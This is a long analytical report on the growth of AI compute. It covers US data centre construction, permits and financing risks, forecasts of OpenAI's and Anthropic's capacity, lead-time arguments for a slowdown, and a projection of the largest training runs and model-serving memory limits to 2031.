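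Permits became a larger risk during the year. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed local bans on data centres because the bans mostly covered places with little construction. In September, Texas, one of the largest markets, stopped issuing data centre permits. It resumed in November, but the incoming governor has promised a new pause from 19 January. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that the new pause would delay about 3 GW, or about 7 GW if approvals were slow afterwards. Only 16% of the capacity that Rystad expects still needs approval. Slow construction is a bigger problem, and is already pushing nearly a third of the capacity expected for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

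### How firm each kind of commitment is

A commitment is firm if withdrawing from it is expensive, or if the capacity would exist even without the original buyer. The table lists the kinds of commitment from weakest to strongest.

| Commitment | What it involves | Who pays if the buyer withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Press announcement | A public intention | Nobody, apart from planning costs |
| Option on land or power | A fee for the right to buy later | The buyer loses the fee |
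| Lease | Rent, usually from the date of delivery | The tenant, unless the lease allows an exit |
| Take-or-pay contract | Payment whether or not the buyer uses the capacity | The buyer, as long as it is solvent |
| Non-cancellable chip order | The price of the chips | The buyer, who may be able to resell them |
| Building under construction | Money already spent on the site | The owner and its lenders, and the tenant if it has signed |
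| Powered building | A site ready for chips | The owner, until it finds another tenant |

This ranking is approximate. A chip order is strong evidence that the chips will exist, but it doesn't show where they will run or whether the data centre will be ready. A take-or-pay contract with a financially weak company can be less reliable evidence than an ordinary lease with Microsoft.

An announcement alone is very weak evidence that a data centre will be built. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that of 583 projects announced worldwide in 2025, 526 had not started construction by June 2026. The data company GlobalData rated only 31 of those 526 as highly likely to start. Knuhtsen and colleagues take a project seriously once it has at least two of the following: land, a definite source of power, and permits.

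Leases are stronger commitments, but tenants sometimes cancel them. Microsoft cancelled some in 2025, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). Whether another tenant takes the capacity depends on demand. After Oracle and OpenAI gave up their expansion at Abilene, Microsoft became a customer there, and work on a 450 MW building for it began in October.

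The exit terms of large rental contracts matter as much as the price. In June 2026 Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month until mid-2029 to use about 110,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $8,400 per chip per month, according to The Tribune's *AI infrastructure struggling to keep pace with surging demand* (2026). SpaceX can borrow against this income if Google must pay whether or not it uses the chips, but if Google can leave with two years to run, SpaceX might have to replace about $22 billion of rent.

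Projects can be delayed when nobody will accept that risk. In Kenya, for example, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a $1 billion data centre and wanted the government to guarantee payments for its capacity. The talks failed, and the project was delayed and may shrink.

American utilities now also want protection against buyers who change their minds. For contracts signed from January 2027, Virginia will require a 14-year commitment and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. The developer of a 1 GW campus could have to put up $1.5 billion, about 14% of the construction cost at Turner & Townsend's Dallas benchmark of $10.51 per watt. That is enough to deter a developer from reserving power in several places when it plans to use only one. Buyers of on-site power equipment typically pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold their place in the queue. If a buyer drops out, the manufacturer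 can give the slot to the next in line.

Nvidia bears part of the risk that customers cancel chip orders. If they did, it would still be bound by its commitments to suppliers, and would have to find other buyers or absorb the cost of parts it could not return. It therefore has a strong reason to sell the chips, even at a lower price.

### Whether money could break the schedule

In August 2026 Epoch AI published Campbell Hutcheson's case study of Anthropic's financing. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the study concluded that a lack of money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Since then the financial news has got worse, and Anthropic's ability to raise money is poor evidence of whether companies with weaker sales can do so.

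The largest buyers, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, according to Bloomberg's count (The Next Web, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. These commitments make the hardware for 2027 more certain, because the companies will owe much of the money even if demand falls. They also limit what the companies can spend on new orders, which would mostly affect hardware for 2029 and later.

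Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than they take in. Both have large, profitable businesses and can cover the difference from savings or by borrowing, so a shortage of cash is unlikely to stop buildings they have already started. It could lead them to order less for 2028. Roughly half of the US capacity that Goldman expects for that year is not yet under construction.

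OpenAI is more exposed because it needs new money from investors to keep expanding, and companies such as Oracle are relying on its promises when they build. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. In the third quarter it reportedly took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Trouble at OpenAI could affect hardware as early as 2027 if a building were finished but nobody had paid for its chips. The effect would be greater in 2028, because Oracle has already moved several of OpenAI's data centres from 2027 to that year.

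AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November, and the main index of American chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Lower share prices don't stop construction already under way, but they make it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares and can make lenders cautious. Companies that build with borrowed money and have few other sources of income are most at risk. Even for them, the risk is mainly to projects that have not started, and so to hardware for 2028 and 2029.

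Any slowdown caused by the November sell-off should appear first in construction starts. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) found that developers started 8.4 GW from July to September, 28% less than in the previous quarter, which was a record. In October they started another 4.6 GW, the second-highest monthly figure on record. These figures predate the sell-off, so the winter figures will be the first to reflect any effect.

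For now, a single buyer who withdrew would probably be easy to replace. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) reports that customers worldwide leased a record 18 GW in the third quarter, while the share of vacant space almost halved. Tenants are already signing contracts for delivery in 2028, according to JLL's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (2026). But if investors lost confidence in the whole industry, the companies that might have taken over the space would also be cutting back.

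### A discount for 2027

Rystad Energy counts 300 GW of US data centre capacity announced for 2027 to 2030, of which 191 GW is planned for 2029 and 2030. That leaves 109 GW for 2027 and 2028. If half of this is due in 2027, about 55 GW of facility power has been announced for that year.

Estimating how much capacity will open in a given year requires subtracting from the announced total both the projects that will never be built and those that will open after the year ends.

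**capacity added in 2027 = announced capacity × share that is real × share of that which is on time**

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced for 2027 | 55 GW | 55 GW | 55 GW |
| Share that is real | 50% | 66% | 80% |
| Share of that which is on time | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| Capacity added in 2027 | about 17 GW | about 25 GW | about 37 GW |

The middle estimate uses Rystad's forecast of 121 GW by 2030. That total includes 49 GW of the capacity planned for 2029 and 2030. The remaining 72 GW is 66% of the 109 GW planned for the two earlier years. Nearly a third of the expected capacity is slipping past its planned year, so about 70% of it should be on time.

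The low estimate counts only the half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 that is already under construction or has a roof, and applies Goldman's cautious 60%. This is roughly what would happen if a financial shock stopped all new construction at the start of 2027. Even then, the estimate is probably too low, because buildings due in 2027 should be further along than those due in 2028.

The high estimate assumes that some doubtful projects succeed, or that unannounced ones take their place, as SpaceX's expansion of Colossus 2 did in 2026. It uses an on-time share of 85%, the upper end of the range implied by Goldman's figures for 2026.

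Splitting the 109 GW evenly is the weakest assumption. If only 40% were due in 2027, the middle estimate would fall to about 20 GW. But the calculation also leaves out projects that miss 2026 and open in 2027, which could add between 3 and 8 GW. Goldman's October forecast, which includes these delayed projects, implies 26 GW of additions in 2027.

All three estimates cover every kind of data centre, so the capacity available for AI would be smaller. Even so, the low estimate is about as much as the United States added in all of 2026.

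## OpenAI's compute growth and the forecasts that it will slow

Much of the capacity that opens in 2027 will go to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose fleets have grown faster than the world total. OpenAI's growth is better documented. Its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that it had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Capacity roughly tripled each year, although the first figure is so heavily rounded that growth in 2024 could have been anywhere from 2.2 to 4.3 times. Because chips also became more efficient, computing power roughly quadrupled each year.

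In an April 2026 memo, OpenAI told investors that it expected to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027 and about 30 GW by 2030, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* The memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 and 7 to 8 GW in 2027, but OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives higher projections for Anthropic from the newsletter Measured AI. In the table below, OpenAI's 12 GW for 2027 is Epoch AI's illustrative reading of "low double-digit", and OpenAI's 2026 figure comes from outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites.

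| End of year | OpenAI | Growth | Anthropic | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | | | |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 3.0 times | | |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 3.2 times | 1.4 GW | |
| 2026 | 5–6 GW (forecast) | 2.6–3.2 times | 5 GW (forecast) | 3.6 times |
| 2027 | about 12 GW (plan) | 2.0–2.4 times | 7–9.5 GW (forecasts) | 1.4–1.9 times |
| 2028 | | | over 15 GW (forecast) | at least 1.6 times |
| 2030 | about 30 GW (plan) | 1.4 times a year | | |

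Going from 5 or 6 GW to 12 GW in one year would be difficult. OpenAI would need another 6 to 7 GW of IT power, or roughly 7 to 10 GW of facility power. That is 30 to 40% of the middle estimate for the capacity the United States will add in 2027, though some of OpenAI's sites are abroad. At 12 GW, OpenAI would have about 14 million H100-equivalents even if none of the new chips were better than a GB200, compared with about 16 million running worldwide at the end of 2025.

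OpenAI plans for its compute growth to slow sharply after 2027, to about 36% a year. But distant targets tend to rise. In January 2025, OpenAI promised to secure 10 GW in the United States by 2029, and it announced this April in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed that figure. Most of the secured capacity is not yet running, but the deals show how far ahead the company now orders capacity.

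### A year of extra lead time for each tenfold increase

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho argued that developers' compute would soon grow more slowly. They reasoned that investors don't know what a much larger fleet would earn, so they fund it in stages and check the returns from each stage before funding the next. They also expected each stage to take longer than the last, because larger fleets need things that take longer to build.

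The main argument for expanding in stages is that mistakes have become so expensive. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a fleet a thousand times larger would cost at least a thousand times as much. Edelman and Ho mention an economic model, GATE, in which the best course would be to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. They doubt that result and note that investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024.

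Their estimates of lead time run from renting a few chips to building a new chip factory.

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
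| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Larger orders of chips take longer to fill. A cloud customer can reserve chips a few days ahead, while Meta waited six months for 10,000 Nvidia chips for a research cluster. A chipmaker expanding a factory waits 12 to 18 months for machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, and then must install them and get production running well. A developer spending $300 billion might need tens or hundreds of millions of chips. TSMC made only one to two million H100s in 2024, so that order would require new factories.

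Edelman and Ho conclude that lead time grows by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in compute. It grows by a year or less between $3 billion and $30 billion, but by two to three years between $30 billion and $300 billion. Most of the predicted delay therefore comes from building chip factories. TSMC builds these for all its customers at once and can start before any single developer has placed an order, so a developer need not wait the full four to five years.

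Edelman and Ho estimate that OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion in mid-2025 and was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars, 67 times as much, in 5.3 years, or late 2030. They estimate that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

A single extra wait can't account for a delay that long. Sixty-seven times is 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding 1.8 years once would give the second half of 2032. To reach 2035 the waits have to accumulate, with each stage starting only after the previous one has finished. One simple schedule that does this divides the growth into steps of 2.2 times. Each step takes the usual year plus the extra lead time for the scale already reached:

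**length of step in years = 1 + log₁₀(compute at the start of the step ÷ $15 billion)**

| Compute reached | On trend | Extra wait in this step | With accumulated waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | mid-2026 | none | mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | mid-2027 | 0.3 years | late 2027 |
| $160 billion | mid-2028 | 0.7 years | mid-2029 |
| $351 billion | mid-2029 | 1.0 years | mid-2031 |
| $773 billion | mid-2030 | 1.4 years | late 2033 |
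| $1 trillion | late 2030 | 0.6 years | late 2034 |

The last step is only a third of the usual size, so its extra wait is shorter.

The result depends heavily on how much lead time each tenfold increase adds, and Edelman and Ho are inconsistent about it. Their chart adds a year, but near the end of the article they write that it could plausibly be four months instead of eight. The schedule above reaches $1 trillion in mid-2033 if each tenfold increase adds eight months, and in early 2032 if it adds four, which is little more than a year later than the trend.

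Edelman and Ho's forecast depends even more on whether developers wait for one stage to finish before starting the next. If a company orders its 2029 data centres while it is still building those for 2027, it can respond to a longer lead time by ordering earlier, and its compute can keep growing at the same rate. Ordering earlier is riskier because the company knows less about future demand, and the forecast depends on investors refusing to take that risk.

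They apply the argument to a developer's whole stock of chips. The largest training runs could keep growing fivefold each year for another year or two if developers used a bigger share of their chips for those runs.

### Running out of compute to take over

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in a study published in May 2026, without assuming that investors wait. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute can grow faster than the world's supply only until little of that supply is left for them to take over.

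The newest estimates, which Epoch AI published in September, cover five frontier developers. Each developer's compute grew at least as fast in 2025 as the world's total stock of compute, which roughly tripled.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8 times |
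| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0 times |
| SpaceX's AI lab | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 3.1 times |

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because both labs share their parent company's chips with other parts of the business. Anthropic's figure is based mainly on the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo. That figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's spending, since in 2025 it spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute but supposedly had about three-quarters as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year. It also uses a lot of Amazon's Trainium chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's but do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest chips.

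The estimate of how much compute was running worldwide at the end of 2025 depends on how long chips take to install. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If chips take one quarter to start running, about 16 million were in operation, and OpenAI and Anthropic had 18% of them. With a lag of two quarters, the total falls to 12 million and the two companies' share rises to 24%. Epoch AI's best guess for that share in May was 15 to 20%.

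Even a correct average lag can give the wrong total if some chips wait much longer than others. Suppose a third of all chips start immediately and the rest wait a year. With the stock tripling every year, 11 million of the 20 million would be running, compared with 7 million if every chip waited a year. Long delays across the whole industry can't stay hidden for many years, though, because customers would eventually stop buying chips they couldn't install.

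Epoch AI's example starts with a share of 20%. The two companies quadruple their compute every year and the world triples its own, so they grow a third faster:

**share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t***

The share reaches 40% after 2.4 years and 80% after 4.8. It would reach 100% after 5.6 years, which is impossible in practice because Google, Meta and many others need chips too. Starting from 15% would delay the 80% mark by only about a year. The difference in growth rates matters much more. If the two companies grew 15% faster than the world instead of 33%, they would need almost ten years to reach 80%.

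Much of the remaining compute is also hard to get. Five large technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. They have committed much of it to long contracts or their own products. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, which took capacity away from a competing lab. By then, the hourly price of chip time had risen about 30% that year, and Epoch AI thinks the two companies' buying was the most likely reason.

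### How fast chip production can grow

Once OpenAI and Anthropic can't take a larger share of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that this supply will grow more slowly. World AI capacity used to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year and now grows by about 2.2. The forecast is that this factor will fall to 1.25 by 2031, when capacity would reach about 370 GW, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026. These figures measure power, so computing would grow somewhat faster.

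The main limit in this forecast is extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), the process that prints the finest patterns on leading chips. Europe 2031 assumes that about 700 EUV machines will exist by 2031. If they made only AI chips, they could produce enough for 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. If they spent half their time on AI chips, they could produce enough for 390 to 430 GW, only a little above the forecast. Memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, could limit production sooner.

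On this forecast, OpenAI's plan would use only a small share of the world's supply. OpenAI's 1.9 GW was about 6% of world AI capacity at the end of 2025, and 30 GW would be about 10% in 2030. If OpenAI keeps to the plan, something other than world supply will slow its growth, most likely money. The limit Epoch AI describes would matter only if OpenAI and Anthropic tried to keep quadrupling their compute.

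### The evidence from 2026

In May 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, according to The Standard's *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*. Spending was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, so it grew 2.4 times in 2025 and would grow 3.1 times in 2026. Even without longer lead times, OpenAI would have reached $50 billion a year only in early 2027 on Edelman and Ho's trend.

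The $50 billion is a projection, but OpenAI's results are consistent with it. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports the third-quarter revenue and loss, which together imply costs of about $21 billion. A quarter of the planned compute spending would be $12.5 billion, or about 60% of those costs.

Brockman also said that OpenAI's computing had cost about $30 million in 2017. Growth from that to $50 billion over nine years averages 2.3 times a year. In Edelman and Ho's table, a company whose spending grows that much goes from renting chips with no wait to building very large data centres, which takes two or three years. If longer lead times slowed growth as their model implies, some slowdown should already be visible, but OpenAI's growth has been faster in the last two years than its earlier average. Edelman and Ho could reply that OpenAI was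 a small research organisation in 2017 and its spending then depended on donations rather than lead times. Their schedule also predicts only a few months of delay by 2027, so spending in 2026 is weak evidence about the much longer waits they expect in the 2030s.

The contracts are a better test, and they count against the idea that developers wait for returns before ordering more compute. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus while its existing data centres still cost it more than they earned (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In November Anthropic reported purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September. That is about four times Anthropic's annualised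 spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, when it spent $8.95 billion. Both companies are ordering later stages long before the earlier ones are running.

They can do this because others pay for the buildings and chips. Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). If investors start insisting on returns before each new stage, as Edelman and Ho expect, the cloud companies, landlords and lenders who carry this risk will probably be the first to do so.

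OpenAI's longer-term budget points to slower growth. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation put compute and infrastructure spending at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. If that total includes the $50 billion for 2026, spending would have to grow by about 65% a year to use up the rest, reaching about $370 billion in 2030. Growth of 2.2 times a year would cost $2.1 trillion over the same period. Some of the increase from OpenAI's February target of $600 billion may be due to a broader definition, since the earlier figure covered only compute.

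There is less evidence about shares of world compute, because nobody has yet measured the world total for the end of 2026. Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined 10 or 11 GW by then, more than three times their capacity a year earlier. Epoch AI expected the two companies' computing power to grow about four times in 2026 and the world's about three times. If both estimates are right, they now have about a quarter of the world's running AI compute.

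### What could keep compute growing

Edelman and Ho acknowledge that builders can shorten lead times. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, though a project of that size typically took two years. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, and robots might one day speed up construction. If better tests could predict what a larger model would earn, investors might not need to wait for a finished product.

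Some lead times have since turned out shorter than the article assumed. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion campus in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects January 2028. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, although the table gives two to three years for spending on that scale. Parekh reports that prefabricated power and cooling equipment from one large supplier halves the usual installation time. A developer launched a new 330 MW campus in Louisiana in October 2026, and Anthropic expects its first compute there in the second quarter of 2027.

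Developers can also divide a large order into smaller ones. OpenAI's contract with the cloud company TensorWave, from November 2026, provides 457 MW of AMD chips spread over several data centres. The first should be available in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both companies have been looking for sites of only 20 to 30 MW because their gigawatt projects are taking so long. The search is evidence for Edelman and Ho's view that lead times are a real constraint. Smaller sites offer a way around them, but only a limited one, since a single gigawatt would take 33 to 50 such sites.

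SpaceX would be the strongest counterexample. Musk wants to build 10 GW in 2027 alone. According to Barrientos, in *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Build More AI Computing Power*, SemiAnalysis considered this feasible if construction, power, permits and chip supply all went unusually well, and later raised its own projection to about 13 GW. Only about 3.6 GW was under construction. Faster building also doesn't increase the supply of chips, so while chips are scarce, other buyers would get fewer.

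Epoch AI points out that the stock of compute would keep growing even if spending stayed flat, because flat spending still adds new chips every year and each dollar has historically bought about 30% more computing than the year before. The world's stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents. If spending had stayed at its 2025 level, the stock would have reached about 37 million after one year, 60 million after two and 89 million after three, ignoring chips that wear out. Growth would have fallen from 3 times a year to about 1.5 times by the third year. Developers could train better models with that compute, though the models would probably improve more slowly unless better methods made up the difference.

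For OpenAI and Anthropic to keep quadrupling their compute every year after their share stops rising, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Epoch AI starts from spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, a little under 1% of world output. Doubling that three times gives $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's output, which Epoch AI considers possible only if AI makes the economy grow much faster. The best sign that demand could grow that quickly is Anthropic's revenue, which rose from an annual rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026. But a company can take revenue from other businesses without making the economy larger. Even OpenAI's own forecast of $350 billion in revenue in 2030 is only about 4% of the $8 trillion in spending.

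## A projection of the largest training runs to 2031

A developer gives only part of its compute to any one training run, so its total compute is a poor guide to the size of its next model. The most explicit attempt to estimate model size from total compute is in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of notes on the internet forum LessWrong, and in related posts there. Nesov estimates how much hardware a leading company will have each year until 2030 and guesses how much of it will go to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He then calculates the largest model the company could train and still afford to run.

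The largest training run grows from about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model to 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP for a 2031 model, a factor of about 170.

### The run behind a 2027 model

The 2027 estimate starts from the 3 to 4 GW of IT power that he expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have at the end of 2026. He assigns 1 GW of it to pretraining. That is enough for 730,000 to 930,000 Blackwell dies, a die being a single piece of silicon. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the GB200, contains two. The Abilene campus, designed for about 800,000 dies, is a real example of roughly this size. Each die has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, and he assumes that the chips achieve 40% of it for three months:

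**800,000 dies × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^27 FLOP**

This is about 150 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The inputs differ a lot in quality.

| Input | Value for 2027 | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of a die | 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | Disclosed | Nvidia's specifications |
| Chips per building at Abilene | up to 50,000 | Disclosed | The developer's announcement |
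| Power of a rack with 144 dies | 140–180 kW | Inferred | Estimates for similar racks |
| Company's compute at the end of 2026 | 3–4 GW | Inferred | Interviews, contracts and past growth |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | | Inferred | The design of Nvidia's next chips |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 40% | Guess | Close to Llama 3.1's figure |
| Length of the run | 3 months | Guess | |
| Share of the company's compute | 25–33% | Guess | |

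The share given to pretraining is the most important guess, because no developer publishes it. If OpenAI still uses about half of its compute for research and development, as it did in 2025, a run on 30% of its chips would use 60% of its research compute for three months. A company might do that for its main model of the year. A run on only 10% of the chips would come to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, while one that used the full gigawatt for nine months would come to nearly 2 × 10^28.

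A reader asked him whether the 3 to 4 GW came from an interview in which an industry analyst expected each company to have 5 or 6 GW by the end of 2026. He replied that the analyst's figure also counts chips that cloud companies use to serve the developers' models to their own customers, and that he had based his own figure on several less specific clues. Epoch AI faces the same problem in its estimates and says it is debatable whether to count this capacity. It makes sense to leave it out of a forecast of training runs, because the developer can't train on those chips.

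### The series from 2023 to 2031

The same calculation gives a figure for every year. Each model trains on hardware that was running by about the end of the previous year.

| Model of | Power for pretraining | Hardware | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 MW | 20,000–25,000 A100s | 2.1 × 10^25 | |
| 2024 | 50 MW | 32,000 H100s | 2 × 10^26 | 9.5 times |
| 2025 | 150 MW | 100,000 H100s | 6 × 10^26 | 3.0 times |
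| 2026 | 300 MW | 200,000 H100s or similar | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.2 times |
| 2027 | 1 GW | Blackwell | 6 × 10^27 | 4.6 times |
| 2028 | 3 GW | Blackwell | 2 × 10^28 | 3.3 times |
| 2029 | 5 GW | Rubin | 8 × 10^28 | 4.0 times |
| 2030 | 7 GW | Rubin | 1 × 10^29 | 1.3 times |
| 2031 | 11 GW | Feynman | 2.2 × 10^29 | 2.2 times |

Training compute grows by an average factor of 4 a year until 2029 and 1.7 a year after that. Part of the jump in 2024 comes from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles a chip's speed. Without that switch, the average factor to 2029 would be about 3.5 a year. The slowdown after 2029 is less sharp than it looks because the projection uses Rubin chips for both the 2029 and 2030 runs, so the 2030 run gains only from extra power. From 2028 to 2031, compute grows by an average factor of 2.2 a year.

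The early entries are estimates too. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, but this series includes a run of 2×10^26 FLOP for a 2024 model. He thinks that run probably produced GPT-4o, but OpenAI has never disclosed how much compute it used to train the model.

Growth slows because the world's annual additions of AI capacity level off at about 45 GW. Nesov reads SemiAnalysis figures as additions of 43 GW in 2027, 41 GW in 2028, 47 GW in 2029 and 49 GW in 2030. He projects that a leading company will grow from 10 GW at the end of 2027 to 17 GW in 2028, 28 GW in 2029 and 40 GW in 2030. That would require it to raise its share of each year's additions from about 16% to 24%, and its compute would still grow only 1.4-fold in 2030.

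The 10 GW figure for 2027 is fairly well supported. It is close to OpenAI's plan, and *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) forecast that SpaceX would have built about as much by then. The 40 GW figure for 2030 is well above the 30 GW that OpenAI plans. Using 30 GW and the same share for pretraining would lower the 2031 run to about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP, a small change for a forecast five years ahead. The speed of Feynman, the Nvidia generation due in 2028, is also a guess.

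The 3 GW for the 2028 model would equal about 3 million H100s, more than any single site is likely to have by the end of 2027 unless SpaceX expands as fast as Musk has announced. The developer would probably have to link several sites. According to a 2025 estimate, a 2 GW system split between sites would need between 4 and 70 pairs of optical fibres to keep the parts synchronised. The same source considered this feasible for a company that arranged it in time, because cables over land hold hundreds of pairs.

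### How memory limits the size of a model

A company also has to be able to serve the model it has trained. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chips have to read parameters from their memory. A large model is spread over a rack of closely linked chips. If one rack is too small, several racks can each hold part of the model, but every token then has to pass through all of them in turn, which makes the model slower.

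He sets a target of 80 tokens per second for each user. Models can predict several tokens ahead and check them together, so he assumes each pass through the racks yields three tokens. A pass can then take up to 37.5 milliseconds.

A rack of GB200 chips has about 14 terabytes of memory, and reading all of it takes 24 milliseconds. Half of the memory holds parameters, and the other half holds the model's working notes on the conversations in progress. Each rack in the line needs 12 milliseconds to read its parameters, and reading the notes for one conversation adds 12 milliseconds in total:

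**time per pass = 12 milliseconds × (number of racks + 1)**

Two racks take 36 milliseconds, which is just fast enough, and three take 48. Two racks have about 14 terabytes for parameters. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the largest model they can serve at this speed has between 27 and 28 trillion parameters. The newer GB300 rack has more memory, at 20 terabytes, but takes 36 milliseconds to read in full, so only one rack fits within the time limit. This makes the largest practical model smaller, at 20 trillion parameters.

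By this estimate, memory was the main limit in 2024. The best model developers could have trained then would have had about 4.2 trillion parameters, but their servers could run only about 1.3 trillion at the target speed. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, probably had around 7 trillion parameters. On the best servers likely to have been available, it could have produced at most 44 tokens per second.

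The limit has since eased. His 2026 model has 10 trillion parameters and fits in one GB200 rack. Rubin's full memory can be read about twice as fast, so four racks can work in sequence and serve up to 83 trillion parameters, more than the 30 trillion he expects in 2027. For 2028 he expects a 240-trillion-parameter model, which needs a much larger system.

When he made the projection, that system was Kyber, a cabinet in which 144 of Nvidia's most powerful chips act as one computer. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped from 2027 to 2028 because a circuit board was hard to make, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. Nvidia answered that its roadmap was intact, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) notes that the company did not say whether it meant the original or a revised one.

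Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe an eight-rack system that Nvidia had unveiled in March. Nesov at first speculated that it could make models with tens of trillions of parameters practical a year earlier than Kyber would. He dropped the idea when SemiAnalysis suggested that the system would be too expensive to sell in large numbers. After the Kyber delay he came to see it as the likely replacement, which Nvidia later confirmed. The system should have about 110 terabytes of memory, as much as he had expected from Kyber, so the forecast for 2028 still holds with the new hardware. It could serve models of 110 to 330 trillion parameters, depending on the number format.

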